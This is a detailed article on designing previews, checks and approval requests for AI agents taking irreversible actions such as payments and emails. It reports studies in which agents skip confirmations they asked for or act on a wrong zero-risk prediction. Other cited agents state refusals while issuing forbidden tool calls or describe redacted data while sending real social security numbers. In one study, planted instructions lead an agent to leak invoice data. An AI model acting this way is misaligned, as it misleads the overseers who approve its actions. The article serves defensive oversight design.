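A preview of the notice should list every address that will receive it, including blind copies, and mark any that are outside the firm. Software can also block messages to domains that the firm hasn't approved, which would stop most invented addresses. But as Nylas notes, this check can't catch a message to the wrong person at an approved company.

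The preview should let the reviewer open the exact attachment that the call would send, because a file called "March invoice" may contain something else. Email providers' own checks are little help in catching this. The *Sandbox Mode* of CM.com, another email provider, validates attachments and message size only to check whether the service would accept the message.

The hardest part is finding out who will receive mail sent to each address. If an address is a mailing list on the firm's own system, the software can look up the members and show them. But the address for the Harlow Print notice forwards to 46 people through Harlow Print's system. The mail transfer standard includes a command, EXPN, for listing the members of a mailing list. If Harlow Print's server returned the list, the preview could show 46 recipients instead of one, and a reviewer would have good reason to stop and check.

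In practice, the server probably wouldn't answer. The standard allows operators to disable the command, and many do, partly because spammers could use it to collect addresses. The law requires banks to answer questions about account holders, but mail operators have no similar duty. If the server doesn't answer, the preview should say "one address, number of readers unknown", because "one recipient" would suggest that the software had checked.

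### When the facts change after the dry run

A dry run computes an action's effects only for the state of the world at that moment, so even a perfect simulation can give a wrong preview if that state changes before the agent takes the action (state drift).

Suppose the software prepares the Harlow Print preview at 10:00. It shows that the payee matches, the invoice has not been paid, and the payment will leave a balance of €5,420. At 10:20, the firm's bookkeeper, who doesn't know that the agent is handling the invoice, pays it by hand. At 10:40, the reviewer approves the agent's payment. Harlow Print gets the money twice, and the firm's balance falls to €1,240. A more accurate simulation would not have prevented this, because every line of the preview was correct at 10:00.

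Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested what happens when data changes between a check and the action that relies on it. They used 16 types of operation on a real database, such as restarting a job or deleting a file. In one setup, the software checked the relevant record and then made the change without checking again. When the researchers altered data in the gap, 45.5% of the changes were unsafe, the same as with no check, so the check gave no protection against later alterations. They deliberately timed the alterations to fall in the gap, so the figure doesn't show how often such alterations cause harm in practice.

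But many changes don't matter. One of the operations in the study puts a copy of some data into use, which is safe only if the copy has passed validation. Updating an audit field changes the record but doesn't make the copy unsafe, whereas a failed validation does. Similarly, a €12 card charge would make the preview's balance slightly wrong but wouldn't be a reason to stop the Harlow Print payment, whereas the bookkeeper's payment would be. The preview should therefore record the facts the approval depends on, such as the invoice being unpaid, so that the software can recheck them just before it executes the call.

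The wording of the call also affects how much damage drift can do. Althoubi tested 640 edits to program files, written in several formats. When the edits identified the text to replace by line number, a shift of one line led to silent damage in 99.1% of cases. Edits that quoted the exact text either worked or failed with an error. A payment call can have the same weakness as an edit that relies on line numbers. If the agent's call is to pay "the latest invoice from Harlow Print" and the April invoice arrives before the reviewer approves, the firm will pay the wrong invoice. If the call specifies the invoice number, account number and amount, the new invoice doesn't change the payment.

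## When the action cannot be simulated

The firm's software can check the payee's name and compute the new balance, but it can't simulate how Harlow Print will react to the payment or what will happen when 46 people read the email. For these effects, a developer can ask a language model for a prediction or rely on the agent's own description. The firm can also change the action so that a mistake does less harm.

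### What no dry run reaches

Some effects are unknown only because the firm has no tool for checking them. The forwarding list behind Harlow Print's address already exists on a mail server, and Harlow Print's administrator could read it out over the phone. A supplier's ordering system also has fixed rules, but without a test mode, nobody outside the supplier can try them. The same is true of the automatic fraud checks that a bank runs after the firm submits a payment. Banks have good reason not to offer a test mode for these checks, since a criminal could use it to find a payment that passes.

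Other effects depend on choices that people have not made yet. If the firm pays twice, Harlow Print's bookkeeper may return the money or credit it toward next month's bill. One of the 46 readers may forward the notice to a competitor. If a fraud check flags the payment, a bank employee may have to decide whether to release it.

To tell these apart, the firm can ask whether someone with access to every system involved could answer the question today. If so, it can contact that person or look for a supplier that offers the tool. If not, it can only estimate how people will respond and limit the harm from a bad response.

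Sometimes an agent only needs to wait for the other party's answer, but agents don't always wait. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent making a group reservation in a simulated workflow. The agent had asked the provider a question and noted that checking first would be "an extra round trip but safer". It then submitted the reservation without an answer.

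### Asking a model to predict the outcome

A developer can have a language model predict what a tool would return by giving it the pending call, the tool's specification and the history of the task. ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues released in 2023, used this method so that researchers could look for dangerous agent behaviour without building every tool or risking real damage. It was meant for testing agents before release, not for previewing a particular payment.

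A simulated tool has to invent whatever it doesn't know. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) prompts a model to check whether a call is valid and then produce a realistic result with "concrete, specific data". One of its sample errors is for an email with no recipient, which a model can easily detect. But if the call is a valid bank transfer, the model may produce a reference number that no bank has issued. This does no harm in training, but in an approval request it would look like evidence. Specialised simulators have the same limitation. According to the grading instructions for *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model that simulates agents' environments, the simulator has no access to the real environment's state.

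Tools simulated by a language model can still catch mistakes. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined them with fixed rules and let agents rehearse whole tasks before using the real tools. In a set of simple calls, its checks caught every formal error, such as a missing argument, and 63% to 71% of errors in meaning, such as giving a company's name where the tool required its stock symbol. GPT-5.5 completed 87.9% of a set of customer-service tasks with rehearsal, compared with 85.5% without it.

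The researchers warn that simulated results may be wrong when a tool depends on a hidden or changing database, such as an airline's list of free seats. They suggest actually running the tools that only read data and simulating only those that change something. For the Harlow Print payment, the agent would look up the real balance and supplier record, and a model would make up the bank's response to the transfer. All the useful facts would come from the real lookups, which the firm's preview already includes.

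Predictions of how people will respond tend to be too favourable. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers dealing with a service agent, then gave the same role to 31 language models. The simulated customers were too cooperative, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to change their approach quietly instead of objecting. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to real customers, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

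The choice of simulator also affects the result. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. These studies involved customer-service conversations, but a firm should be equally wary if a model predicts that Harlow Print's bookkeeper will readily return a duplicate payment.

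A developer can also use predictions to block actions. Zhao and colleagues tested this with four models on simulated office tasks. When every eligible action had to pass a check of its predicted risks, scores for following the safety rules rose by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100. But the agents used about 6.3 times as much text, and one model's task-completion score fell by more than eight points. When the agents could choose whether to request a prediction, safety scores changed by anywhere from -3.4 to +2.6 points. On simulated household tasks, required predictions had mixed results.

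Some of the benefit may come simply from stopping the agent and making it try again. For two of three models, safety scores rose further when the researchers kept the predictor's verdict but replaced its explanation with irrelevant text, although the agents completed less of their work. When the researchers reversed the predictions, one model's safety score reached 90.1, probably because it did too little to break many rules; its completion score fell to 13.7.

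A reassuring prediction can also make an agent more likely to go through with a mistake. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, an agent asked for a prediction before submitting a compliance report because the filing was irreversible. The predictor reported zero risk, and the agent went ahead. The evaluator found that the agent had broken an access rule. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of stand-ins for real environments, warns that a confidently wrong stand-in can be worse than none.

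Zhao and colleagues modelled their predictor on *SafePred* (2026), which has similar limits. Its developers traced failures to weak reasoning by the predicting model and gaps in the written safety policy. Smaller models also tended to mistake reasonable exploration for serious risk.

Even accurate predictions are of little use if the agent doesn't ask for them or misreads them. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents try out moves on an exact copy of a game or robot task. Most models did worse on average with this option, though the GPT-5 family did not. Some agents used simulation in fewer than 1% of cases. The models are now fairly old, but it is still safer for a developer to have software run an available check automatically than to let the agent decide whether to run it.

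### What a model learns from its own predictions

When an agent predicts the outcome of its own action, the prediction may add nothing to what the agent already knew. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested this in ALFWorld, a text-based household in which an agent does chores such as putting a clean mug in a coffee machine. Because the household follows fixed rules, ordinary planning software can calculate the best next action.

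The experiment used 1,590 decisions, each with four candidate actions, one of which was impossible at that moment. A language model wrote a note about each candidate and then rated the candidates from 1 to 9. The agent took the one with the highest rating. Only the notes differed between versions of the experiment. In one version, the model predicted what would happen. In another, it stated what the action was for, without predicting the result. A placebo version used neutral text of the same length as the prediction, and a further version gave the true result, obtained by running the action. The table shows how often each of three openly available models chose a best action.

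| Note about each action | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Neutral text (placebo) | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Statement of intent | 69.6% | 86.4% | 87.0% |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| True result | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

The models' own predictions did no better than the placebo. Accuracy rose by 8 to 11 points when the notes contained true results and fell by 5 to 8 points when the researchers swapped the predictions between candidates, so the models were using the notes.

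The predictions failed to help mainly because they were wrong about whether an action was possible, or were right in cases where the model would have avoided the impossible action anyway. Llama-8B predicted success for 86% of the impossible actions, even though its instructions included the message that the household returns when an action fails. The two larger models did so for about a quarter. In one case, Llama-8B was already standing at a rubbish bin when it considered going to it. It predicted that it would arrive and find the CD it was looking for, which raised the rating of this useless move above that of the best action, picking up the CD.

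Over whole tasks, however, predictions did help. They raised Qwen-27B's success rate across 134 new games from 81.3% to 90.3%, about the same as with true results (88.8%). But when the agent followed a prediction that an object would be in a new place, the object was there only 32% of the time. Notes that only recalled what the agent had already seen at each location raised the success rate to 87.3%, which is two thirds of the gain from predictions.

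Chen and Chen conclude that much of the benefit of predictions comes from restating known facts when the agent chooses an action. In one game, the agent had to find a watch. Without predictions, it searched the same 12 shelves twice and failed. With them, it moved on to other places and finished in 16 steps, although it never went to the one place where it had correctly predicted a watch.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker for Gemma-31B, the other model they tested on whole games. Its success rate rose by 6.0 points with predictions but by only 1.5 with recalled facts, a change that was not statistically significant. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Pouplin and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the explanation from a different design. Its agent records short facts after each attempt at a task, such as the location of a hole, and uses them to predict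 the results of its next moves. When the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, they found that the recorded facts accounted for most of the improvement.

The household results apply only partly to payments. A wrong guess in ALFWorld usually wastes a step or two before the agent can look somewhere else, whereas a wrong bank transfer may cost €4,180, with no second attempt. The single-decision results, where predictions did not help, are therefore a better guide to whether an agent should trust its own prediction about a payment. ALFWorld also has no banks or bookkeepers whose choices could affect the outcome. The models were fairly small, so stronger ones may predict better.

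The note also has a different reader. In the experiment, the model that wrote a prediction also judged it, so it already had most of the relevant knowledge. An employee who approves a payment may not have opened the invoice, so facts the agent repeats from it could be new to them. Knowledge did transfer between models in the experiment. Llama-8B's accuracy rose by 5.0 points when it read the stronger Qwen-27B's predictions. But Llama-8B's predictions lowered the accuracy of both larger models, so a firm that has a weaker model predict outcomes for a more capable reviewer could make that reviewer less accurate.

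For the Harlow Print payment, the reviewer can check that the invoice total is €4,180 and that the account number comes from the supplier's record. It would therefore be more useful for the agent to report those facts than to predict that the money will arrive tomorrow.

### What an intent description is worth on its own

Without a preview, the reviewer has only the tool call and the agent's description, but the description can still expose a misunderstood instruction. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay "the March invoice", meaning the one for printing done in March, and the agent writes, "I will pay the invoice dated 3 March, for the February brochures." The user can see the mistake at once. A dry run might not have revealed it, because a payment for the wrong invoice can pass every technical check.

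Even a longer description can't include an effect that the agent doesn't know about, such as the Harlow Print notice being forwarded. If the reviewer asks who will read the message, the agent may answer "Harlow Print's accounts department", but that is only a guess based on the address.

A description alone can justify approving an action's purpose, but not its effects. In Chen and Chen's experiment, statements of intent improved single decisions by at most 1.9 points, far less than true results did. But they raised Qwen-27B's success over whole games by 5.2 points, so stating a purpose may help an agent keep working toward its goal during a long task.

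### Delays and holds

When nobody can predict an action's effect, the firm can sometimes delay making the action final. A familiar example is "undo send" in email. Ask Leo!'s *How Does "Undo Send" Work?* explains that Gmail waits before sending the message, rather than retrieving it afterward. The wait is five seconds by default, and users can extend it to 30 (Levine, 2023, *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*). The University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* warns staff and students that they can't get the message back after that.

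Thirty seconds is enough for someone who notices a missing attachment just after pressing "Send", but not for someone who isn't watching the agent. Summer Yue spent about two minutes telling her agent to stop clearing her inbox. The Undo button is also a feature of Gmail's own apps, so it may not cover messages an agent sends another way. A developer can create a longer delay by holding outgoing messages in a queue for, say, an hour, but this only helps if someone reads the queue or new information arrives in that time.

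A firm can delay a bank transfer by scheduling it for a later date. Under the EU's payment directive, the payer can generally cancel a scheduled transfer until the end of the business day before that date. If the agent schedules the Harlow Print payment for Friday, the firm has until the end of Thursday to cancel it, after which the payment is as final as any other transfer.

Card payments allow a different kind of delay. The card issuer reserves the money first, and the seller collects it later. *Place a hold on a payment method*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, gives the example of a hotel that reserves the full price before a guest arrives and collects it when the guest checks out. The hold usually lasts seven days for online payments that the customer starts, and four days and 18 hours for Visa payments that the seller starts. The seller can collect less than the full amount,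 which releases the rest, but usually can't collect a second time.

Some holds can last longer. Stripe's *Place an extended hold on an online card payment* describes holds of up to 30 days, depending on the card network and type of business. For most types of business, Visa's extension excludes bill payments, so it may not be available for an invoice. A longer hold also ties up the customer's money for longer. Cancelling a hold doesn't always free the money straight away, because the card's issuing bank decides if and when to release it, according to Mollie's *Place a hold for a payment*.

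A hold is safer than a delayed email for an inattentive customer, because a forgotten hold expires without paying the seller, while a forgotten email is still sent. Some settings remove this advantage. Stripe is testing an option that automatically collects the money about six hours before a hold expires. WooCommerce's *Authorize and Capture Guide*, for users of its online-shop software, warns that in some configurations the shop collects payment immediately for orders placed through AI agents, even if the owner has chosen to collect later.

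Holds are most useful to a firm whose agent charges customers, since the seller decides when to collect the money. The firm in the example is the customer, so it could use a hold only if Harlow Print accepted cards and agreed to wait. Even then, Harlow Print would decide when to collect. Stripe doesn't support holds for some bank-based methods, including iDEAL and SEPA direct debit.

### A €1 test transfer

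The firm can also send a small part of the payment first. The agent pays Harlow Print €1, someone at the firm asks whether it has arrived, and the agent then sends the remaining €4,179. The firm can stop before the second transfer, so it loses only €1 if the account is wrong. The second transfer is still as final as a single payment would have been.

What the test reveals depends on the error.

| Error | What happens to the €1 | Does the test reveal the error? |
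|---|---|---|
| The account doesn't exist | The bank rejects or returns it | Yes |
| The account belongs to another supplier | It arrives there | Only if the firm asks Harlow Print |
| A fraudster put their own account number on the invoice | The fraudster receives it | Only if the firm asks Harlow Print using contact details it already had |
| The agent misread the total as €4,810 | It arrives normally | No |
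| The firm has already paid the invoice | It arrives normally | No, unless Harlow Print mentions it |
| The bank's fraud checks would stop a larger payment | It arrives normally | No |

The firm's bank may show a transfer as completed whether the money went to Harlow Print or to a stranger. The firm therefore needs Harlow Print to confirm that it received the money, and must not use a phone number or address from a suspicious invoice to ask. A €1 test payment also would not reveal that the agent had misread the total. The agent would go on to send the other €4,809, and the test would have made the payment look safer than it was.

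The second transfer must use the same account number as the first. If the agent looks the number up again and picks a different one, the test no longer applies. The firm's duplicate check may also flag the second transfer because both have the same invoice number. The software should treat the two transfers as parts of one payment and check that they add up to €4,180.

A bank transfer within the EU can take until the end of the next business day, so the test may delay the main payment by a day or two. If the test takes a five-minute phone call and one extra approval, at €40 an hour, it costs about €4. It is then worthwhile if the chance that it would catch an account error is above about 0.1%. That is plausible for a new supplier or a changed account number, but less so for an account that Harlow Print has already confirmed. The test adds less if the banks' name check has returned a match,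 although a fraudster's account can match the name on a fraudulent invoice.

### Test messages and caps

The email equivalent is to send the message to the user first. This can reveal a broken link, a missing attachment or a name that the software failed to fill in, and the user can take as long as they like to look. It can't reveal a wrong recipient, because the test goes to a different address. The agent should then send exactly the text that the user checked.

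A sender can learn more by messaging one real recipient before the others. The firm could first write to a known contact at Harlow Print and ask who reads the accounts address. If the contact replies that 46 people do, the firm can send the notice to the contact alone. The first message is still irreversible, so it shouldn't contain anything the firm would mind the contact seeing.

Caps limit the damage but don't give anyone more time to catch a mistake. Software refuses any payment above a set amount or any email with more than a set number of recipients. Actions within the cap are still irreversible. An agent limited to €500 per payment could still send ten payments of €450, so the firm should also cap the daily total. A daily limit of €5,000 would stop the agent from paying Harlow Print €4,180 twice in one day, but it would not stop the mistaken payment of €4,810.

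The firm can get a similar limit without relying on the agent's software by giving the agent a separate bank account that has no overdraft and holds only enough money for the approved bills. A cap on email limits how many addresses the agent can write to, but a single address can reach many readers.

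## Writing the approval request

Test transfers and caps limit the cost of a wrong payment, but someone still has to approve the payment based on the text on the screen. Either the agent or ordinary software can write that text. The agent can give the reason for the payment but may describe the payment wrongly. Software can copy the amount and account number straight from the tool call, but the call doesn't contain the reason for paying.

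### Who should write it

In Link, Stripe's digital wallet, the agent writes most of the request. According to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, the agent submits an amount and a "context" of at least 100 characters, which the customer reads when deciding. It can also fill in the items and totals on the approval screen. If it pays with a one-time card number, it supplies the seller's name; for other payment methods, Link identifies the seller. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* says the context is meant to help the person understand the request. But an agent that has misunderstood an order will probably repeat the mistake in both the context and the list of items, leaving the customer with nothing to check them against.

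For some purchases, the seller supplies the facts for the approval request. In Stripe's *Search products and complete payments with Universal Commerce Protocol*, the seller returns the final cart with its items, taxes and total. The agent has to compare the cart with what the buyer expects and stop if anything differs. It must then show the buyer the seller, products, quantity, currency and total.

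ChatGPT's developer mode, which is for people who build and test connected apps, builds the approval request from the tool call itself. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* explains that ChatGPT asks for confirmation before it uses any tool without a read-only label, and that the user can open the full input as JSON, a data format for programs. The JSON is exact, but a bookkeeper would have to find the amount among the field names. OpenAI withholds the call's arguments from the app's own panel inside ChatGPT until the user approves the call, so a payment company can't use that panel to display the pending payment more clearly. In June, OpenAI (2026) let ChatGPT users choose when connected apps ask for permission, for example always or only before making changes. This setting affects how often users see a request, but not what it contains.

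Most requests in Claude Code no longer reach a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier, an automated reviewer that looks for irreversible or destructive actions and for actions outside the user's own environment. If it blocks three calls in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes the agent's own messages, its descriptions of the calls, and the tools' results to stop the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision. When Anthropic restored the agent's messages and the tools' results, the reviewer did worse on cases in which agents had overstepped. When the reviewer saw only the calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked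 things the user had plainly asked for. The published result covers the agent's messages and the tools' results together, so it doesn't show how much harm the agent's explanations did on their own.

Approval text that comes from the software rather than the agent can also be wrong. When Michael and Roesner tried Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, its prompt for permission to delete files stated that the permission would end with the task, but reopening the old task let it use the permission again. A developer can fix an error like this once for every user, but nobody can check an agent's wording in advance because the agent writes new text each time.

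The layout of an agent's words strongly affects how often they differ from its actions. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em poker. The models reasoned in writing, stated a decision on a labelled line, and then gave the action in a fixed format. Wang first used a simple program to extract the decision from the reasoning by searching for phrases such as "should raise". The extracted decision contradicted the action 26.4% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When Wang read the decision from the labelled line instead, the figures fell to 0.7% and 1.8%.

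Most of the apparent mismatch came from the program, which often picked out the wrong option because the models mentioned several before choosing one. An employee who skims a paragraph about whether to pay by card or bank transfer could make the same mistake. The agent's decision should therefore have its own field, which software can compare with the call.

The models' decisions were less consistent with their reasons. In another test, Haiku estimated its chance of winning, stated a rule for when to raise, and then decided. Of 653 wrong decisions that Wang could analyse, 218 (33%) broke a rule that Haiku had just stated correctly, nearly always by playing too cautiously. In one hand, Haiku should have raised according to its own estimate and rule, but it just matched the bet, citing its hand's "marginal strength". Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut such lapses from 13.9% to 6.8%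 of decisions. For another model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, they made up only 8% of errors.

Wang's players had nothing to gain by misdescribing a bet. Under more pressure, what a model writes can contradict its tool calls. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models requests that tried to get them to break workplace rules on sensitive data. Even when instructed to check that each action was authorised, the models refused in words but also made a forbidden call in 219 runs, about 5% of the total.

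Cartagena and Teixeira scored the model's final message, which came after the calls. Some models may have fetched the data first and then declined to share it, so the 5% doesn't measure how often agents misdescribe a call that is still waiting for approval. But some of GPT-5.2's runs closely resemble that case. The model's text had placeholders for sensitive details such as social security numbers, while its call arguments contained the real numbers. A reviewer who approved an email based on that text would think the numbers had been removed.

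Software should therefore write the factual part of the request from the tool call and the check results. The call is what will run, so there is no reason to show the reviewer a paraphrase, even one that is right 99% of the time.

### What the agent's explanation adds

The agent should still explain its action, because the call alone rarely shows whether the action matches the user's request. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared about this match as well as whether the action was permitted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

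An explanation can also expose an error in the agent's reasoning. Suppose the firm pays only for work it has received, and the agent writes that the brochures have not arrived but that it will pay because the invoice is due. Wang found this kind of lapse in Haiku, and a reviewer can spot it only if the request shows the agent's reasons.

A wrong explanation can still persuade people. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI model. They varied whether the model's answer was correct, whether it included an explanation, and whether it included links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. Sources made them rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer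 when its explanation contradicted itself.

The result suggests that each claim in a request should come with its evidence, although answering questions isn't the same as approving payments. A link may not be enough, since Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people rarely clicked on sources. If the agent states that the invoice is for €4,180, the request should show the invoice line with the total.

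A developer can also have a model write the explanation from a record of what the agent did. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026), software first turned the record into a structured report, and a model then put the report into words. Human raters compared these accounts with ones from a model that was only told to explain the record. The accounts based on the report got higher ratings in 80 of 104 comparisons, tied in 23 and lost in one. All of the accounts explained finished tasks, not pending actions. If the report is wrong, an account that follows it faithfully will be wrong too.

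The reviewer needs to be able to tell the explanation apart from the facts, whoever writes it. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, recommends displaying an agent's analysis as ordinary text and a pending action as a preview with a confirmation button. Nearly all the students were dissatisfied with the email task because the agent sent the email without showing it to them first. They didn't want the agent to interrupt them when it was only searching for files.

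Anthropic's experience suggests leaving the agent's explanation out when the reviewer is automated. A human reviewer may have no other way to learn why the agent chose this invoice, so for them the explanation can go at the end of the request, under a label such as "Agent's explanation, not checked".

### What the request should contain

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general handbook, lists five elements for an approval screen: a plain-language summary, a colour showing how reversible the action is, buttons to approve, reject or modify it, a panel with the agent's reasons, and a notice of what happens if nobody responds. These are a good start, but a reviewer could see all five and still miss a payment to the wrong account. The fields below would make that less likely.

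| Field | Who fills it in | What it helps the reviewer notice |
|---|---|---|
| The user's original words | Software, copied from the conversation | An action that goes beyond the instruction |
| Exact arguments | Software, from the tool call | A wrong amount, account or recipient |
| Computed effects | Software, from the preview | A low balance or an unexpected change |
| What nobody can undo | The developer, for each type of action | A reason to take more time |
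| What is unknown | Software, from checks that failed or don't exist | A question to ask before approving |
| Evidence for each claim | Software, with a link or an extract | A claim with nothing behind it |
| The agent's explanation | The agent, under a label | A misunderstood purpose |

The user's original words matter because an instruction can be related to an action without authorising it. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its automated reviewer had let through. In most of them, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't authorised it to overwrite the project's shared history. When the request shows the instruction next to the exact action, a reviewer can check whether the instruction covers the action.

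A colour code is less useful for payments and emails. Every bank transfer would be red, whether routine or disastrous. A sentence such as "You can cancel this payment until the end of Thursday" is better.

Letting reviewers modify an action is useful if they spot a wrong amount, but any edit creates a new call. The software then has to run the checks again, because the old results apply to a different payment. If nobody responds, the safe default is to do nothing. In Link, a request expires after 30 minutes.

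A request with all these fields takes longer to read than a single sentence, and people read less carefully when they see many similar requests. Software can reduce the reading time by putting failed checks first and collapsing long details that it has already compared.

### When a permitted step completes a forbidden workflow

Even an approval request that shows an action's exact arguments may not reveal a problem that began several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a supplier's note containing planted instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to use the email tool, the auditor is an approved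 recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the file would break the user's instruction to share only the totals.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. In a local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, the call itself contains the evidence, but to detect a cumulative one, the reviewer has to connect the call with earlier steps. An honest mistake by the agent, such as attaching the wrong spreadsheet, could have the same result as the planted note.

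The proposed Cumulative Consent Ledger shows the user's restriction word for word, the exact call, and the combined effect of that call and earlier steps. Each claim links to the recorded events behind it. In the example, the screen shows that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that the pending email would send it to the auditor. It doesn't indicate whether this breaks the user's restriction.

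To find such connections, a monitor records the calls that the agent actually issues and tracks where data goes. When the agent writes a file from *k* inputs, the monitor gives the file the combined ancestry of all of them:

*L*(new file) ⊇ *L*(input 1) ∪ … ∪ *L*(input *k*)

Here *L* is the set of sources a file descends from. The monitor includes inputs the agent may have read without copying anything, to avoid losing track of sensitive data. Before a risky action, the monitor compares the expected effect with the user's restriction and returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation, or unknown, which means that part of the record is missing.

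In the auditor example, the file's origin alone doesn't show whether it is legitimate, because a legitimate file of totals also comes from the raw rows. The monitor therefore has to check how the agent made the file. A reviewer who sees only the file's origin on the screen has the same difficulty, so it would be clearer to state what the file contains.

Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the request on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one version and made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's rules. The tasks involved email and calendars, online documents, and purchasing, with up to 12 steps each. The log and ledger versions contained the same facts, so any difference in results between them comes from how the facts were organised.

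| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

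Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 points when reviewers saw the log instead of the short description, and by another 8.3 points when they saw the ledger. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as subject and number of steps, the ledger's advantage over the log was 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so the ledger may be no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals. Reviewers decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, though the interval for that difference barely excludes zero.

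The ledger did not help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. Reviewers approved seven of 30 such requests with the ledger and seven of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and that a small diagram might work better. Reviewers who used the ledger also approved seven of 40 local violations, although the evidence was in the call itself.

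Better requests also led people to refuse more harmless actions. If the study's rates applied to the Harlow Print payment, and the payment had a 1% chance of being wrong, moving from the short description to the ledger would save about €12.90 in expected losses and cost about €0.19 in extra reading time. It would also lead the reviewer to refuse nearly six more of every 100 correct payments. The firm would still save money overall unless each mistaken refusal cost more than about €220, and most would require only a second look at the invoice.

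The study's rates may be better than those in everyday work. Half the requests were malicious, so the volunteers had reason to be suspicious, whereas an employee might see one wrong payment in 100. Only 20 people used each version, and the researchers didn't preregister their analysis (publicly commit to it before seeing the data). They also didn't test what happens when the ledger's summary is wrong. A confident but false statement of the combined effect could mislead a reviewer who would have found the truth in the log.

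The summary's error rate depends on the monitor, which Hossain and colleagues tested separately. The monitor detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven, and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised five false alarms in 120 harmless cases. It detected 38 of 40 local violations but only 69 of 80 cumulative ones, and only 16 of those 80 when the researchers removed its memory of earlier steps. Without the user's restriction to compare against, it detected 30 and raised three times as many false alarms, so a general warning about sensitive actions can't replace the user's own words.

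The researchers also let the monitor block actions without a human reviewer. Harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 of 120 malicious runs with one small agent model, and from 58 to 7 with another. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. The tests used scripted variants of only 24 attack scenarios, and the monitor had a complete record of the agent's actions. With an incomplete record, it caught 51 of 80 cumulative violations. Because the software also blocked every "unknown", the share of harmless tasks completed dropped to 76.7%.

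Hossain and colleagues recommend that the monitor block clear violations and send unknown cases to a person with a note on what evidence is missing. A firm whose agent uses tools from several suppliers should expect many unknown cases, because it will rarely have a complete record.

### Two requests for Harlow Print

A poor request for the payment might be a single message from the agent:

> **Pay Harlow Print?** The March invoice is due and the details check out.

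A good one would look more like this.

| Part | What the reviewer sees | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Pay Harlow Print's March invoice and let them know" | User's message |
| Payment | €4,180.00 to the account ending 2291, today | Tool call |
| Amount | Same as the invoice total | Invoice, with the total visible |
| Payee | Name and number match, and the number is the one on file | Harlow Print's bank, supplier record |
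| Duplicate | No earlier payment for this invoice | Payment records |
| Balance | Falls from €9,600 to €5,420 | The firm's bank |
| Can't be undone | Once the bank has the order, the firm can't insist on getting the money back | Payment rules |
| Unknown | Whether a colleague has paid without recording it | No check available |
| Agent's explanation, not checked | "This is the only unpaid invoice from March." | Agent |

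The poor request leaves out the amount, so it would read the same if the agent had entered €4,810. The good request would include a warning that the payment is €630 more than the invoice.

The approval request should identify the account as well as the payee, because the bank will route the payment by account number alone. Few people can reliably compare two long numbers by eye, so software should compare them and the request should show the result. The request should also show the last four digits and let the reviewer open the full number.

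A reviewer who reads "The details check out" can't tell which details the agent checked, or how. The good request lists each check with its source. It also includes the user's instruction, because the reviewer may be a colleague who never saw it.

The reviewer can act on the line about what is unknown by asking the bookkeeper before approving. The agent's explanation comes last, and a reviewer who knows of another invoice from March can see that the explanation is wrong.

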